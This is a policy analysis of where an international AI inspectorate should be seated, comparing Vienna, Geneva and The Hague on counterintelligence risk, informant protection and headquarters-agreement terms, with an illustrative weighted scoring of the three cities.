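The lack of public cases in Geneva is just as hard to interpret. For states negotiating over a seat, their own intelligence services are a better source than the public record, because they know from experience how quickly each host reacts to a warning. The services' answers will depend on which side they are on, so it would be worth asking those of several rival countries.

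## Arguments over where an AI inspectorate should sit

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed an AI body with a clear right to inspect computing sites. Austria wants a UN centre for AI in Vienna whose experts would study AI systems, not check whether states comply with an agreement. Leaders of 31 countries have backed a call to explore an institution that could "enable verification". In July 2026, 29 states signed the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

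No published study appears to link the choice of a seat for an AI body to counterintelligence. Research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on chips, data and whistleblowers, so arguments for each kind of host have to draw on the experience of other organizations. That experience suggests choosing an existing hub with a capable security service, at least for an inspectorate that has to start quickly. There is also good reason, from the same experience, not to trust any host completely, including a neutral one.

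### What governments have proposed

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026 with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control* asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds. It names no seat. It also leaves "enable" undefined, so the institution could send its own inspectors or merely approve methods for national authorities to use.

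Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later. The United States and China were not among them, and an inspectorate without them would have no right to visit many of the most important sites. The UK had not signed either, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*.

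Not all the signatories want a new institution soon. According to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the call but suggested in October that states should first cooperate in practical ways, for example through a pilot project for exchanging information on serious AI incidents. The article also reports that 31 countries had joined by 23 October.

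Six governments, including those of France, Canada and the Netherlands, signed a further declaration in Paris on 9 November, together with ten companies. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. This may be an editing error, or the signatories may have disagreed about the word. They put national authorities in charge of oversight, with help from independent evaluators, which falls short of international inspection.

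Austria has made the most specific offer of a seat. Chancellor Christian Stocker proposed a centre in Vienna, and state secretary Alexander Pröll presented the plan on 27 October 2026 at an online meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. The centre could evaluate AI models, develop standards and help states build confidence in each other. News.at reports that the government cites the IAEA and the CTBTO as examples for the centre to follow, and points out that Vienna is the only one of the UN's four main seats inside the EU. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, welcomed the plan.

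Pröll has described something milder than the inspections that the comparison with the IAEA suggests. In his AI agenda of 19 November, published in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), he said that international experts would examine what powerful AI systems can do, and states would use the results as a common basis for decisions. He said the centre was expressly not about new bans or more regulation. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) describes a more ambitious aim, to make Vienna a global hub for AI regulation and security research. The UN has decided nothing, and the centre's tasks and funding are still open.

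The Austrian Greens like the idea of Vienna as a seat but say the government should meet its obligations at home first. Their digital affairs spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, complained in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026) that Austria is more than a year late in setting up the supervision that the EU's AI Act requires. The complaint has little to do with espionage, but an inspectorate would benefit from a host whose officials understand AI.

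A centre that only studies AI could still determine where an inspectorate is later based. Once governments have sent AI specialists to their missions in Vienna and the centre has hired staff, moving to another city would be expensive. States that care about espionage should therefore raise the issue when they discuss the centre, even though it would hold fewer secrets than an inspectorate.

Geneva's claim rests more on meetings than on a formal bid. It hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026) and will host an AI summit in June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The International Telecommunication Union, which already works on technical standards, is also based there. But Geneva is also trying to keep the organizations it already has.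 Ruehl (2026) reports in *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* that EU capitals and Gulf states are using the UN's funding crisis to lure them and their staff away. This competition should help an inspectorate, because a city that is eager to host it may accept stricter security terms.

The OPCW in The Hague is the closest working model for an AI inspectorate, since its inspectors visit private companies as well as government sites. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. Dutch ministers promised in the government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) to work with international partners on a safe transition to AI, but they do not appear to have offered The Hague as a seat.

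China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the Shanghai organization in July 2025. China has presented it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, not as an inspectorate. If its members later gave it the power to inspect, its seat in Shanghai would be a serious obstacle for the United States, because Chinese services would control the surroundings of a body that had to inspect China. China would have the same problem with a seat in New York or Washington.

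The draft agreement that Scher and other researchers proposed in November 2025 describes the clearest inspection powers. Its technical body would carry out challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a violation.

### An existing hub

The main reason to choose Vienna, Geneva or The Hague is that many states already have delegations there. An inspectorate has to consult its members, and a small state can often afford one mission that deals with several organizations but not a new office in another city. If the inspectorate sat elsewhere, the richest members would be the best represented.

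Experienced staff live in these cities too. IAEA inspectors know how to check a government's declarations against what they find on site. OPCW inspectors are used to dealing with factory owners who worry about their trade secrets, as AI companies would. The host countries' police and security services have dealt with international organizations for decades and have files on many of the diplomats who might cause trouble. A security service in a new city would have to build this knowledge from nothing.

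The best objection is that the foreign intelligence officers already posted there have the same head start. Hiring people with local experience also carries a risk, because a foreign service may already have recruited some of them. An IAEA inspector secretly working for a foreign service would look like an excellent candidate, and having passed earlier security checks would make him more convincing.

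This matters more if the inspectorate grows quickly. If it had to hire 200 people in a year, it would take many of them from neighbouring organizations and have little time to vet each one. A slower start would let it mix experienced inspectors with engineers from industry and keep newcomers away from the most sensitive files. But states that sign an AI agreement because they fear imminent danger are unlikely to accept a slow start.

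### A city with few missions

In a city without diplomatic missions, intelligence officers would have no official posts to use as cover and fewer chances to meet inspectors. The host's security service could concentrate on a few visitors instead of several hundred accredited diplomats.

An international body can work without diplomatic missions nearby. The UN climate secretariat has been in Bonn since 1996, although most embassies moved to Berlin after the German government did. Delegates travel to Bonn for negotiating sessions and go home afterwards. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, with foreign delegations in town for a few weeks a year.

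However, climate negotiators know the dates of their sessions months in advance. An inspectorate's member states might have to decide within days whether to approve a challenge inspection, before the suspected state could move its chips or delete its records, so they would want people in the city. They could meet by secure video link, but then the secrecy of the discussion would depend on the security of every capital that took part. Governments that considered the inspectorate important would probably open missions, and the city would slowly lose its main advantage.

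The host might also have interests of its own. Gulf states have money and are competing to host international organizations, and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call. The Emirates is also building very large AI data centres, so an inspectorate in Abu Dhabi would have to inspect its host. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the Emirates hack the phones of activists and foreign officials. Choosing a city with few foreign spies would not make the inspectorate much safer if the host's own intelligence service spied on it.

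A remote seat suits an inspectorate whose members can leave most decisions to its director, because they would have less need for permanent missions there. If the members wanted to vote on each inspection, they would soon open missions, and the seat would have a smaller version of Vienna's diplomatic community.

### A neutral host

Rivals are more likely to accept a host that belongs to neither side. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, two years after Austria declared its neutrality, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. An AI agreement would have to include the United States and China, and neither would want to send its secrets to the other's ally. A neutral host can also expel a spy from either side without acting against an ally.

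A host's neutrality helps only if rival states believe in it. Austria and Switzerland both adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. That August, Moscow rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. China has not treated either country this way, but it might if a dispute over chips forced Europe to choose sides. The host would then lose the advantage that led states to choose it, and moving the inspectorate would be difficult.

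The usual objection to a neutral host is that it receives fewer warnings from other countries' intelligence services. Austria and Switzerland have both had trouble with partner services, mainly over suspected leaks to Russia, which can also happen in an allied country. Better internal controls could win back some of the partners' trust without changing foreign policy. The remaining disadvantage is probably smaller but harder to remove, because NATO members routinely exchange intelligence and have a treaty interest in each other's security.

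A neutral host could in principle receive warnings from both Washington and Beijing, since each has good reason to report the other's spying. That would suit the inspectorate better than close ties with one of them. But each government would also have a reason to make false accusations, for example to get rid of an inspector it disliked, so the host's intelligence service would have to be good enough to check what it was told.

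### An allied host

The case for a host that belongs to an alliance rests on the quality of its security service and the help of its partners. The Dutch had such help when they protected the OPCW in 2018. An inspectorate may benefit more from a large alliance's warnings than from the host's political position, particularly if the main threat comes from a state outside that alliance.

Rivals have accepted such a seat before. The states that negotiated the chemical weapons treaty chose The Hague in 1992, although the Netherlands was a founding member of NATO, and Russia, China and Iran all joined the OPCW. But the Cold War had just ended, and the choice might have been harder ten years earlier.

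Basing an AI inspectorate in the Netherlands raises a difficulty that basing the chemical weapons inspectorate there did not. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands restricts their export to China, partly because the United States urged it to. China could therefore see the Netherlands as a participant in the contest that the inspectorate was supposed to supervise. If Dutch counterintelligence caught a Chinese intelligence officer near the inspectorate, China would probably say that the Netherlands had invented the case to help the United States. It might say the same about a finding by the inspectorate.

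Such suspicions can damage an inspectorate. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, had its headquarters in New York and relied on American intelligence. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced the commission at the end of that year. The reports were not the only cause. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the United States and Britain had bombed it in December 1998. But the reports made it much harder to argue that the inspectors had worked only for the UN.

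An inspectorate in an allied country would need to avoid the same dependence. It could accept tips from the host's intelligence service and give back only what security required. The host might find this unfair, and its service would probably share less over time. An inspectorate therefore benefits most from a strong local service when the two work closely together, which is also when rivals have most reason to object.

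### The host as a possible spy

A host state has opportunities to spy that no foreign service can match. It can often reach the local telephone and data networks, it knows who lives where, and it licenses the builders who work on the inspectorate's offices. Its officers do not need diplomatic cover, and they can learn much without entering the building.

The best-known warning comes from Switzerland. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, which used them for government, diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two services arranged for many of the machines to use weakened encryption, which let them read messages that looked secure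 to the customers. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

Swiss neutrality helped to sell the machines, because buyers who distrusted American equipment could feel safer with Swiss products. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, which suggests that the Swiss label was not enough to reassure some governments.

In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation published the findings about the affair that matter most for choosing a seat. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. It later worked with the Americans and used its knowledge of the weak machines to gather information abroad. The government as a whole learned of this only in late 2019. Before then, a Swiss minister could have assured a guest organization in good faith, but wrongly, that no such operation existed.

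The Crypto AG operation concerned equipment that a company sold to foreign governments. The oversight delegation did not describe a plan to bug the UN, and the affair does not prove that Switzerland spied on organizations in Geneva. It is a strong reason for an inspectorate to refuse encryption equipment that only the host or its companies have examined, but a weaker reason to reject Geneva as a seat, especially since the exposure has made Swiss politicians more alert to the subject.

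Allied hosts have a similar history. In 2020 the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs described Maximator, a secret partnership in which the Netherlands, Germany, France, Denmark and Sweden worked together to read other countries' coded messages. Dutch codebreakers also exploited weak cipher machines from Crypto AG. The Netherlands thus had more freedom to spy than a headquarters agreement's promises would suggest, and partners to share the results with.

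In January 2003 an American signals intelligence official asked Britain for help in monitoring members of the UN Security Council in New York, where the UN has its seat, before a possible vote on war with Iraq. The official wanted to know how delegations would vote. Katharine Gun, a British translator, leaked the request, and the Observer published it that March. The members of an AI inspectorate would have similar secrets before any vote on an inspection or a penalty.

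Choosing the right country cannot remove this risk. The inspectorate could reduce it by buying equipment from several suppliers, letting experts from rival member states examine it, and keeping the host out of its networks. These steps would cost more in a country the members trusted little, but they would be worth taking anywhere. If a host objected to them, its objection would help the members judge how far to trust it.

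### How much the inspectorate has to keep secret

The seat matters less if there is little to steal, which depends partly on how much the inspectorate shares with its members. Existing organizations differ widely in this. The CTBTO gives all its member states access to the data from its monitoring stations. The OPCW passes much of what states declare to the other members, with rules for confidential material. The IAEA reports its conclusions but keeps most of its information about individual countries from other governments.

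An AI inspectorate could share some of its data with every member, as the CTBTO does with its monitoring data. If sensors on chips reported only whether a computing site had stayed below an agreed limit, every member could see the result, and a spy would gain nothing by intercepting it. More detailed data would be harder to share because they could reveal when a company was about to finish a new model or how much computing power an army was using.

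The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closer to full sharing between two governments. Much of what the technical body learned would go to the United States and China, the first members of the executive council. An American or Chinese spy at the seat would then have less to look for. Either side would also find it harder to accuse the inspectorate of favouring the other.

Some information would still need protection, including from the two governments that ran the council.

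| Information | Who should not have it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informants' names | The informant's government and employer | Arrest, dismissal or threats against the family |
| Dates of unannounced inspections | The state that inspectors are about to visit | It hides chips or deletes records |
| Model weights and code | Rival governments and companies | A competitor copies the system |
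| One state's intelligence about another | The state it concerns | It finds and silences the source |
| Details of security weaknesses | Anyone who does not have to repair them | Hackers break into a data centre |

Informants' names and inspection dates are the hardest information to keep secret when the council consists of the United States and China. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret training run, the council would include the government that might want to punish the engineer. The technical body would have to order an inspection without telling China who had made the report, or perhaps even that there was one. The same would apply to an engineer in San Francisco and the American government. A small unit could hold the names and give the council only the facts it needed, but both governments would have to accept that they could not check everything the unit told them.

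Sharing reports also gives spies more places to steal them from. A report held at the seat, in Washington and in Beijing is only as safe as the least secure of the three, and Russia or a private company might find a ministry easier to penetrate than the inspectorate. Moving the seat from Vienna to a quiet town would not protect the copies in the capitals.

Some secrets also need protection for longer than others. The inspectorate has to protect an inspection date for days or weeks, because the date loses its value to a spy once the inspectors have arrived. It has to protect an informant's name for as long as the informant could suffer for it, which may be decades. Model weights fall somewhere in between, because newer systems overtake them. The host therefore has to remain reliable long after the political mood in which states chose it is likely to have changed.

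## Comparing candidate seats and writing security into the agreement

The Hague is the safest of the three cities for an AI inspectorate, but rival states would accept Vienna or Geneva more easily. In the illustrative scoring below, The Hague comes first unless acceptability makes up almost half of the total score. None of the three host states yet has all the laws that an inspectorate and its informants would need. The headquarters agreements of the IAEA, the OPCW and the International Criminal Court (ICC) do not mention espionage, so the inspectorate would have to negotiate its own terms on it.

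### Choosing in five steps

States could make the choice in this order:

1. List what must stay secret, from whom and for how long.
2. Set conditions that every host must meet.
3. Score the hosts that meet them.
4. Negotiate the headquarters agreement.
5. Review the choice at fixed dates.

The list comes first because it shows which secrets the seat will hold. AI companies should help to write it, since they can block an agreement they distrust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest data centres, which would also shorten the list. It also says that American and allied worries about Chinese espionage could keep the main AI states out of a common forum,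 so a convincing list might help to bring about the agreement.

A host is most willing to make promises before states have chosen it. According to Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement*, international organizations secure 19,000 jobs in Austria and add €1.35 billion a year to its economy. States could use a candidate's interest in these benefits by negotiating with two candidates at once and choosing only when the texts of both agreements are ready.

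The OPCW's preparatory commission had approved a draft of the agreement with the Netherlands by January 1997, before the chemical weapons treaty took effect on 29 April. The two sides signed the agreement on 22 May and it entered into force on 7 June, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the OPCW* (1997). The Netherlands had also promised a new office building in an annex to the resolution that set up the commission. The commission then wrote the building's requirements and chose the developer and the design, according to the OPCW's *(Preliminary) Tenancy Agreement and Related Understandings and Supplementary Understandings* (1997). An inspectorate could use such requirements to ask for controlled ground around the building and rooms shielded against eavesdropping.

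The ICC took much longer. Its member states adopted negotiating principles in September 2002, on matters such as when Dutch officials may enter the premises, but the agreement took effect only in March 2008. Setting conditions early therefore does not guarantee a quick result. An inspectorate that opened without an agreement would also lose much of its bargaining power.

The last step is necessary because both the host and the technology will change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to advance every 6 to 24 months, so inspection methods would need constant revision, and new methods create new secrets to protect. A short review every year and a full one every three years would be reasonable, with an extra review after any serious leak.

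### Two conditions for every host

Before scoring anyone, states should insist on two conditions:

- Spying on the inspectorate is a crime, under a law in force before it opens.
- People who report to the inspectorate do not risk prosecution for it.

Each of these is a requirement rather than a scored criterion, because a seat that lacks one cannot make up for it with other strengths. For example, an excellent security service does little for an engineer who is imprisoned for reporting a secret training run.

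The Netherlands already meets the first condition with respect to spying on behalf of a state, and Austria probably would if parliament passed the 2026 bill. Switzerland probably does not. For this purpose, the inspectorate should count as open from the day it hires its first employee, because foreign intelligence services will start targeting it before the official opening.

No host fully meets the second condition, though the Netherlands comes closest. Austria and Switzerland would need exceptions to their offences on business secrets (section 124 and article 273 respectively). Each parliament could state in the law approving the AI agreement that reporting to the inspectorate is lawful.

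The ICC's rules on witnesses offer a model for protecting people who report violations. Article 26 of the *Headquarters Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the host State* protects witnesses from legal process for what they say and do when testifying. The protection continues after they have testified and also covers Dutch citizens and residents. The court's presidency can waive the protection if it would obstruct justice, so a similar clause need not protect someone who invents a violation.

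An inspectorate would have to change this model in two places. Article 26 covers testimony, but an informant's main legal risk may come from copying the files beforehand, so the clause should also cover collecting evidence. ICC witnesses also need a certificate from the court to claim protection, but showing one would reveal that the holder was an informant. The inspectorate could keep the certificate sealed and produce it only if prosecutors brought a charge.

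Some informants will be unable to go home. In 2011, Congolese witnesses at the ICC applied for asylum in the Netherlands. A Dutch court and the European Court of Human Rights later disagreed about how far Dutch jurisdiction reached. A host should say in advance whether it would let informants stay.

The host's law protects only people within its jurisdiction. An engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco would need the same exemption at home, so the AI agreement should require every member to grant it. Even then, a government could punish an informant on another pretext.

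### Scoring Vienna, Geneva and The Hague

If states applied both conditions strictly in December 2026, no candidate would qualify for scoring. The example therefore assumes that all three governments have promised the missing laws and will pass them before the inspectorate opens.

The scores are illustrative and run from 0 (a weakness serious enough to exclude the host) to 4 (a strong record). For officer density, 4 means few foreign intelligence officers.

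| Criterion | Vienna | Geneva | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer density | 1: perhaps 20 to 80 Russian officers | 1: at least 73 in Geneva and Bern in 2023 | 3: expulsions and a cap, but no published count |
| Willingness to refuse and expel | 3: 63 visa refusals since March 2025, after a slow start | 1: stayed out of the 2022 expulsions | 4: expelled 17 Russians at once and accepted retaliation |
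| Service integrity | 1: former officer convicted of spying, appeals pending | 2: suspected leak unproven, controls slow to improve | 3: no recent Russian case known, but some past leaks |
| Partner trust | 2: damaged in 2018, though partners still sent tips | 2: joint work in 2018, but two partners threatened to leave | 4: repeated joint operations |
| Acceptability to rival states | 3: neutral, but an EU member that backs Ukraine | 3: neutral and outside the EU, though Moscow disputes it | 1: NATO member that restricts chip machines for China |

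The first set of weights favours security. It counts service integrity three times, acceptability once and the other criteria twice. The second counts acceptability six times and each of the others once. Both sets add up to 10, so the highest possible total is 40. The sums follow the order of the rows above.

| City | Weights favouring security | Weights favouring acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 18 | 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 18 = 25 |
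| Geneva | 2 + 2 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 17 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 18 = 24 |
| The Hague | 6 + 8 + 9 + 8 + 1 = 32 | 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 20 |

The Hague leads easily on security but comes last when acceptability dominates the weighting. If the four security criteria share the remaining weight equally, The Hague stays ahead of Vienna until acceptability makes up about 47% of the total. Preferring Vienna on these scores therefore means giving acceptability almost as much weight as the four security criteria combined, which is reasonable if China would otherwise refuse to join.

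Vienna's one-point lead over Geneva is too small to be meaningful. If Geneva scored 4 for acceptability because it lies outside the EU, it would win the second comparison with 30 points and tie with Vienna in the first. The Hague's lead on security is more robust. Its score for officer density is based on little evidence, but even if that score were 1, the city would have 28 points.

The table also has a Western bias, since a Chinese official might count a high score for partner trust as a fault. Each of the main rivals should therefore fill in its own table. If one gives a host 0 for acceptability, the others should drop that host, however high its total score.

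### What existing agreements require of the host

The three headquarters agreements have similar structures, but they set different standards.

| | IAEA, signed 1957 | OPCW, signed 1997 | ICC, signed 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the seat | Due diligence against intruders and disturbances | Due diligence, covering security as well as tranquillity | "All effective and adequate measures" for the court's security |
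| Protecting people | Necessary protection in transit | Necessary protection in transit | Effective action to keep them safe and free from interference |
| Official communications | No censorship or interception | Inviolable | Inviolable, no censorship |
| Contact point | None | Office in the Dutch foreign ministry | One on each side |
| Cooperation on security | Only on precautions for Austria's own security | Only on justice and preventing abuse of immunity | General duty on both sides |

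The ICC's terms are the best starting point because they require the host to take effective measures. That duty is not a guarantee, but it demands more than due diligence, which a host can satisfy by making a proper effort even if it fails. An inspectorate in Vienna should expect a weaker first offer, because Austria has kept using the due diligence wording of 1957. In a later agreement with Interpol on an academy, published by the Austrian Parliament, Austria again promises due diligence against people who try to enter the seat without permission.

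All three agreements require the host to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses nearby land or buildings in a way that obstructs the organization's purposes. The drafters probably had noise and building work in mind, but an inspectorate could argue that listening equipment in a nearby flat also obstructs its purposes. The argument would be weaker against antennas on a diplomatic building, which the police cannot enter. A new agreement should explicitly mention interception.

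The OPCW and ICC agreements also require the Dutch authorities to consult the organization before doing underground work at the premises. This matters for security because data cables run underground. Public utility technicians may enter by arrangement to inspect pipes and lines, and an inspectorate should escort them.

### What an AI inspectorate should add

**Threat warnings.** None of the three agreements expressly obliges the host to warn the organization about spies. The ICC's general duty to cooperate on security could cover warnings, but it sets no deadline. An inspectorate could ask for a clause requiring the host to warn it within 72 hours of the host's intelligence service concluding that someone is targeting the inspectorate. The host will want exceptions, since a warning can expose a source or end a useful surveillance operation. Intelligence services also normally need a partner's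 permission before they pass on its information. The clause could let a minister delay a warning for a limited time and oblige the host to ask the partner for permission. Only two or three people at the inspectorate should receive warnings, and the host should be able to bypass any of them who comes under suspicion.

**A named liaison.** The existing contact points deal with everything from visas to taxes, so an inspectorate needs a named officer in the host's counterintelligence service, with a deputy and a phone line staffed at night. Both sides should keep a written record of what they ask each other, which would help the inspectorate's members check that the relationship stayed within its limits.

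**Vetting help.** Host states already learn who works for the organisations they host, but the current reporting rules would not expose an invented childhood like Sergey Cherkasov's. The OPCW must report the arrival and departure of its officials, their families and their domestic staff. The ICC must register its interns with the foreign ministry within eight days of their arrival and show that the interns have enough money, insurance and a lawful right of entry.

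Under the ICC agreement, interns have a right to enter the Netherlands once the court has notified the host state of them. The host state may attach conditions to their visas to protect public order, after consulting the court, but the agreement does not expressly allow it to turn away a suspected spy. The Dutch authorities still turned one away in 2022, and the person's false identity made the refusal easy to defend. A new agreement should state that the right of entry does not cover people who hide their identity.

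The inspectorate would have to vet new staff continually. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors and limits them to seven years of service, so it has to replace at least 14 a year on average. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000, whereas senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would probably leave even sooner, and some would take what they knew to a company they had inspected. The inspectorate could ask the host to respond on each applicant within 30 days and explain any objection, but keep the final decision itself. For sensitive posts it should also ask a second country, which would make it harder for the host to exclude people for political reasons.

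**Limits on mission size.** None of the three agreements limits the size of missions. A limit should go into the AI agreement itself, because a headquarters agreement binds only the organization and the host, not the member states that send the missions. It should apply equally to every member state, for example by allowing each mission 15 accredited people, with temporary places for large meetings. It would achieve less in Vienna or Geneva, where diplomats accredited to other organizations could also take an interest in AI.

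**Protected communications.** Section 15 of the IAEA's headquarters agreement has the strongest wording. It protects official communications from censorship and from "any other form of interception or interference with their privacy". An inspectorate should copy this and extend it to data from its sensors, since much of its information would come from machines. It should also secure the right to choose and test its own equipment and lay its own cables. The OPCW needs the Dutch government's consent for a wireless transmitter, though the government may not unreasonably withhold it once the two have agreed on a wavelength. Such clauses would bind the host state but no other.

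Only the IAEA can decide to move its permanent headquarters. If it leaves Austria, its agreement with the country ends, except for the parts needed for an orderly departure. The OPCW and ICC agreements end only by mutual consent. The treaties that founded those two bodies also name The Hague as the seat, so moving either one would require changing its treaty. An AI agreement should leave the choice of city to a decision its members can reverse.

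Vindobona reported that KAICIID, a Saudi-backed centre for dialogue between religions, left Vienna for Lisbon. A large inspectorate with laboratories and hundreds of families would find moving much harder, and the host would know it. The right to move would still be useful in negotiations, because all three organizations need the host's consent to change their terms. They can take a dispute to three arbitrators, but neither side would want to show intelligence reports to a tribunal.

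The IAEA, the OPCW and the ICC are each entitled to better terms that their host later gives to another organization, where the terms are comparable, so a host may have to extend to them any concession it makes to the inspectorate. If Austria promised to warn an AI inspectorate within 72 hours, the IAEA could ask for the same. The ICC's clause covers more favourable "treatment", so an informal arrangement in The Hague might count too. A host may resist concessions for this reason, but the neighbouring organizations would have a reason to support the inspectorate's demands.

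### Splitting the inspectorate between cities

Because the best seat depends on how states weight the criteria, they might put different parts of the inspectorate in different cities. Diplomatic meetings need a city that rival states accept and where they already have missions. The unit that receives informants needs secrecy and favorable laws. Based on the scores above, states might hold meetings in Vienna or Geneva and receive informants in The Hague.

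Existing organizations work in more than one place. The IAEA may run laboratories outside its main site, and its board approved a separate agreement for those at Seibersdorf, south of Vienna, in 1982, according to the IAEA. The OPCW's agreement counts its laboratories and equipment stores as part of the headquarters, so they have the same protection as the main site even if they are elsewhere in the Netherlands. Article 12 of the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court* allows the ICC to sit in another country if it makes an arrangement with that state.

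Some of an AI inspectorate's work would be spread across different places wherever it had its seat. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to AI chips, so many of them would work at data centres far from the seat. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that the parties secure together, on which verifiers could analyse sensitive data. Such a cluster needs guards and electricity, should have few visitors, and would not benefit from being near embassies.

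The main benefit of splitting the inspectorate between cities is that a single traitor or dishonest host government would have access to less of its information. If the staff who handle informants worked elsewhere, a foreign intelligence officer who befriended half the diplomatic staff in Vienna would still not meet anyone who knew an informant's name.

A second site would need about 13 people to staff three guard posts around the clock. If the site were abroad, the inspectorate would also need a second headquarters agreement, both countries would have to meet the two legal conditions, and a second security service would learn about the inspectorate's work.

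Every extra site also creates links to defend. If every pair of sites is linked, two sites have one link, three have three and four have six. A foreign intelligence service could follow staff who travel between sites, or watch the links for sudden increases in traffic.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Some of the informants would be Chinese engineers, so China might accept the inspectorate's council in The Hague more readily than the informant unit. If so, the unit should go to the country China finds more acceptable and rely on its own precautions to make up for that country's weaker security service.

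The inspectorate could sensibly begin with two sites in one country. The informant unit could have its own building, network and small staff some distance from the headquarters, under the same law and the same agreement. It would handle few files, so it would need little communication with the main office. Moving it abroad would make sense only if the members lost confidence in the host, or if most informants turned out to live somewhere with better legal protection. There is a stronger case for putting a shared computing cluster in a second country from the start, because companies' models could be stolen from it.

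### How the choice can go wrong

A promised law may stall, as Austria's 2024 reform did after one coalition party tied it to another bill. Early signs would be a consultation that ends without a date for sending the bill to parliament, a new link to an unrelated law, or a revised draft that no longer covers international organizations. If parliament still had not received the 2026 bill by summer 2027, states considering Vienna should start preparing another city. They can also make the inspectorate's opening conditional on the law taking effect, because Austria would have less reason to hurry once the inspectorate had opened.

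The host may also fear retaliation for expelling spies. Austria has expelled 18 Russian diplomats since 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna’s ‘den of spies’ image* (2026). Eight of those expulsions have come since March 2025, but a dispute over gas, trade or detained citizens could slow the pace again. The inspectorate might see signs of this fear, such as the host warning it about a diplomat but taking no action for months, or asking it to keep an incident quiet. It could ask for a yearly confidential account of how many suspects the host had refused, expelled or left in place, and why. Other members could also promise in advance to expel officers alongside the host, so that it did not face Moscow or Beijing alone.

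Liaison can turn into surveillance, usually in small steps. A liaison officer might ask for inspectors' travel plans to protect them on the road, then for the names of people they meet, and finally for the source of a tip. The ICC agreement shows how a host could gain this kind of influence. The court has to follow security directives "as agreed with the host State", but a separate article obliges individuals to follow the directives necessary for their safety that the authorities give them. An inspectorate should insist that both kinds of directive require its agreement. It should also list in writing what the liaison officer may never ask for, beginning with informants' names and the dates of future inspections. If requests start coming by telephone instead of in writing, the director should tell the members.

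If the inspectorate left security to the host alone, nobody would be watching its own staff, because the host's officers work outside the building. This is an easy mistake to make when the inspectorate has a tight budget and the host already has police and an intelligence service. One sign of it would be the lack of a security chief with direct access to the director, or of anyone who regularly checked who had opened which files. Another would be a lack of reported approaches. If several hundred people worked in Vienna or Geneva for two years and none of them reported an odd invitation from a diplomat, they would probably have stopped reporting such invitations or never have learned whom to tell.
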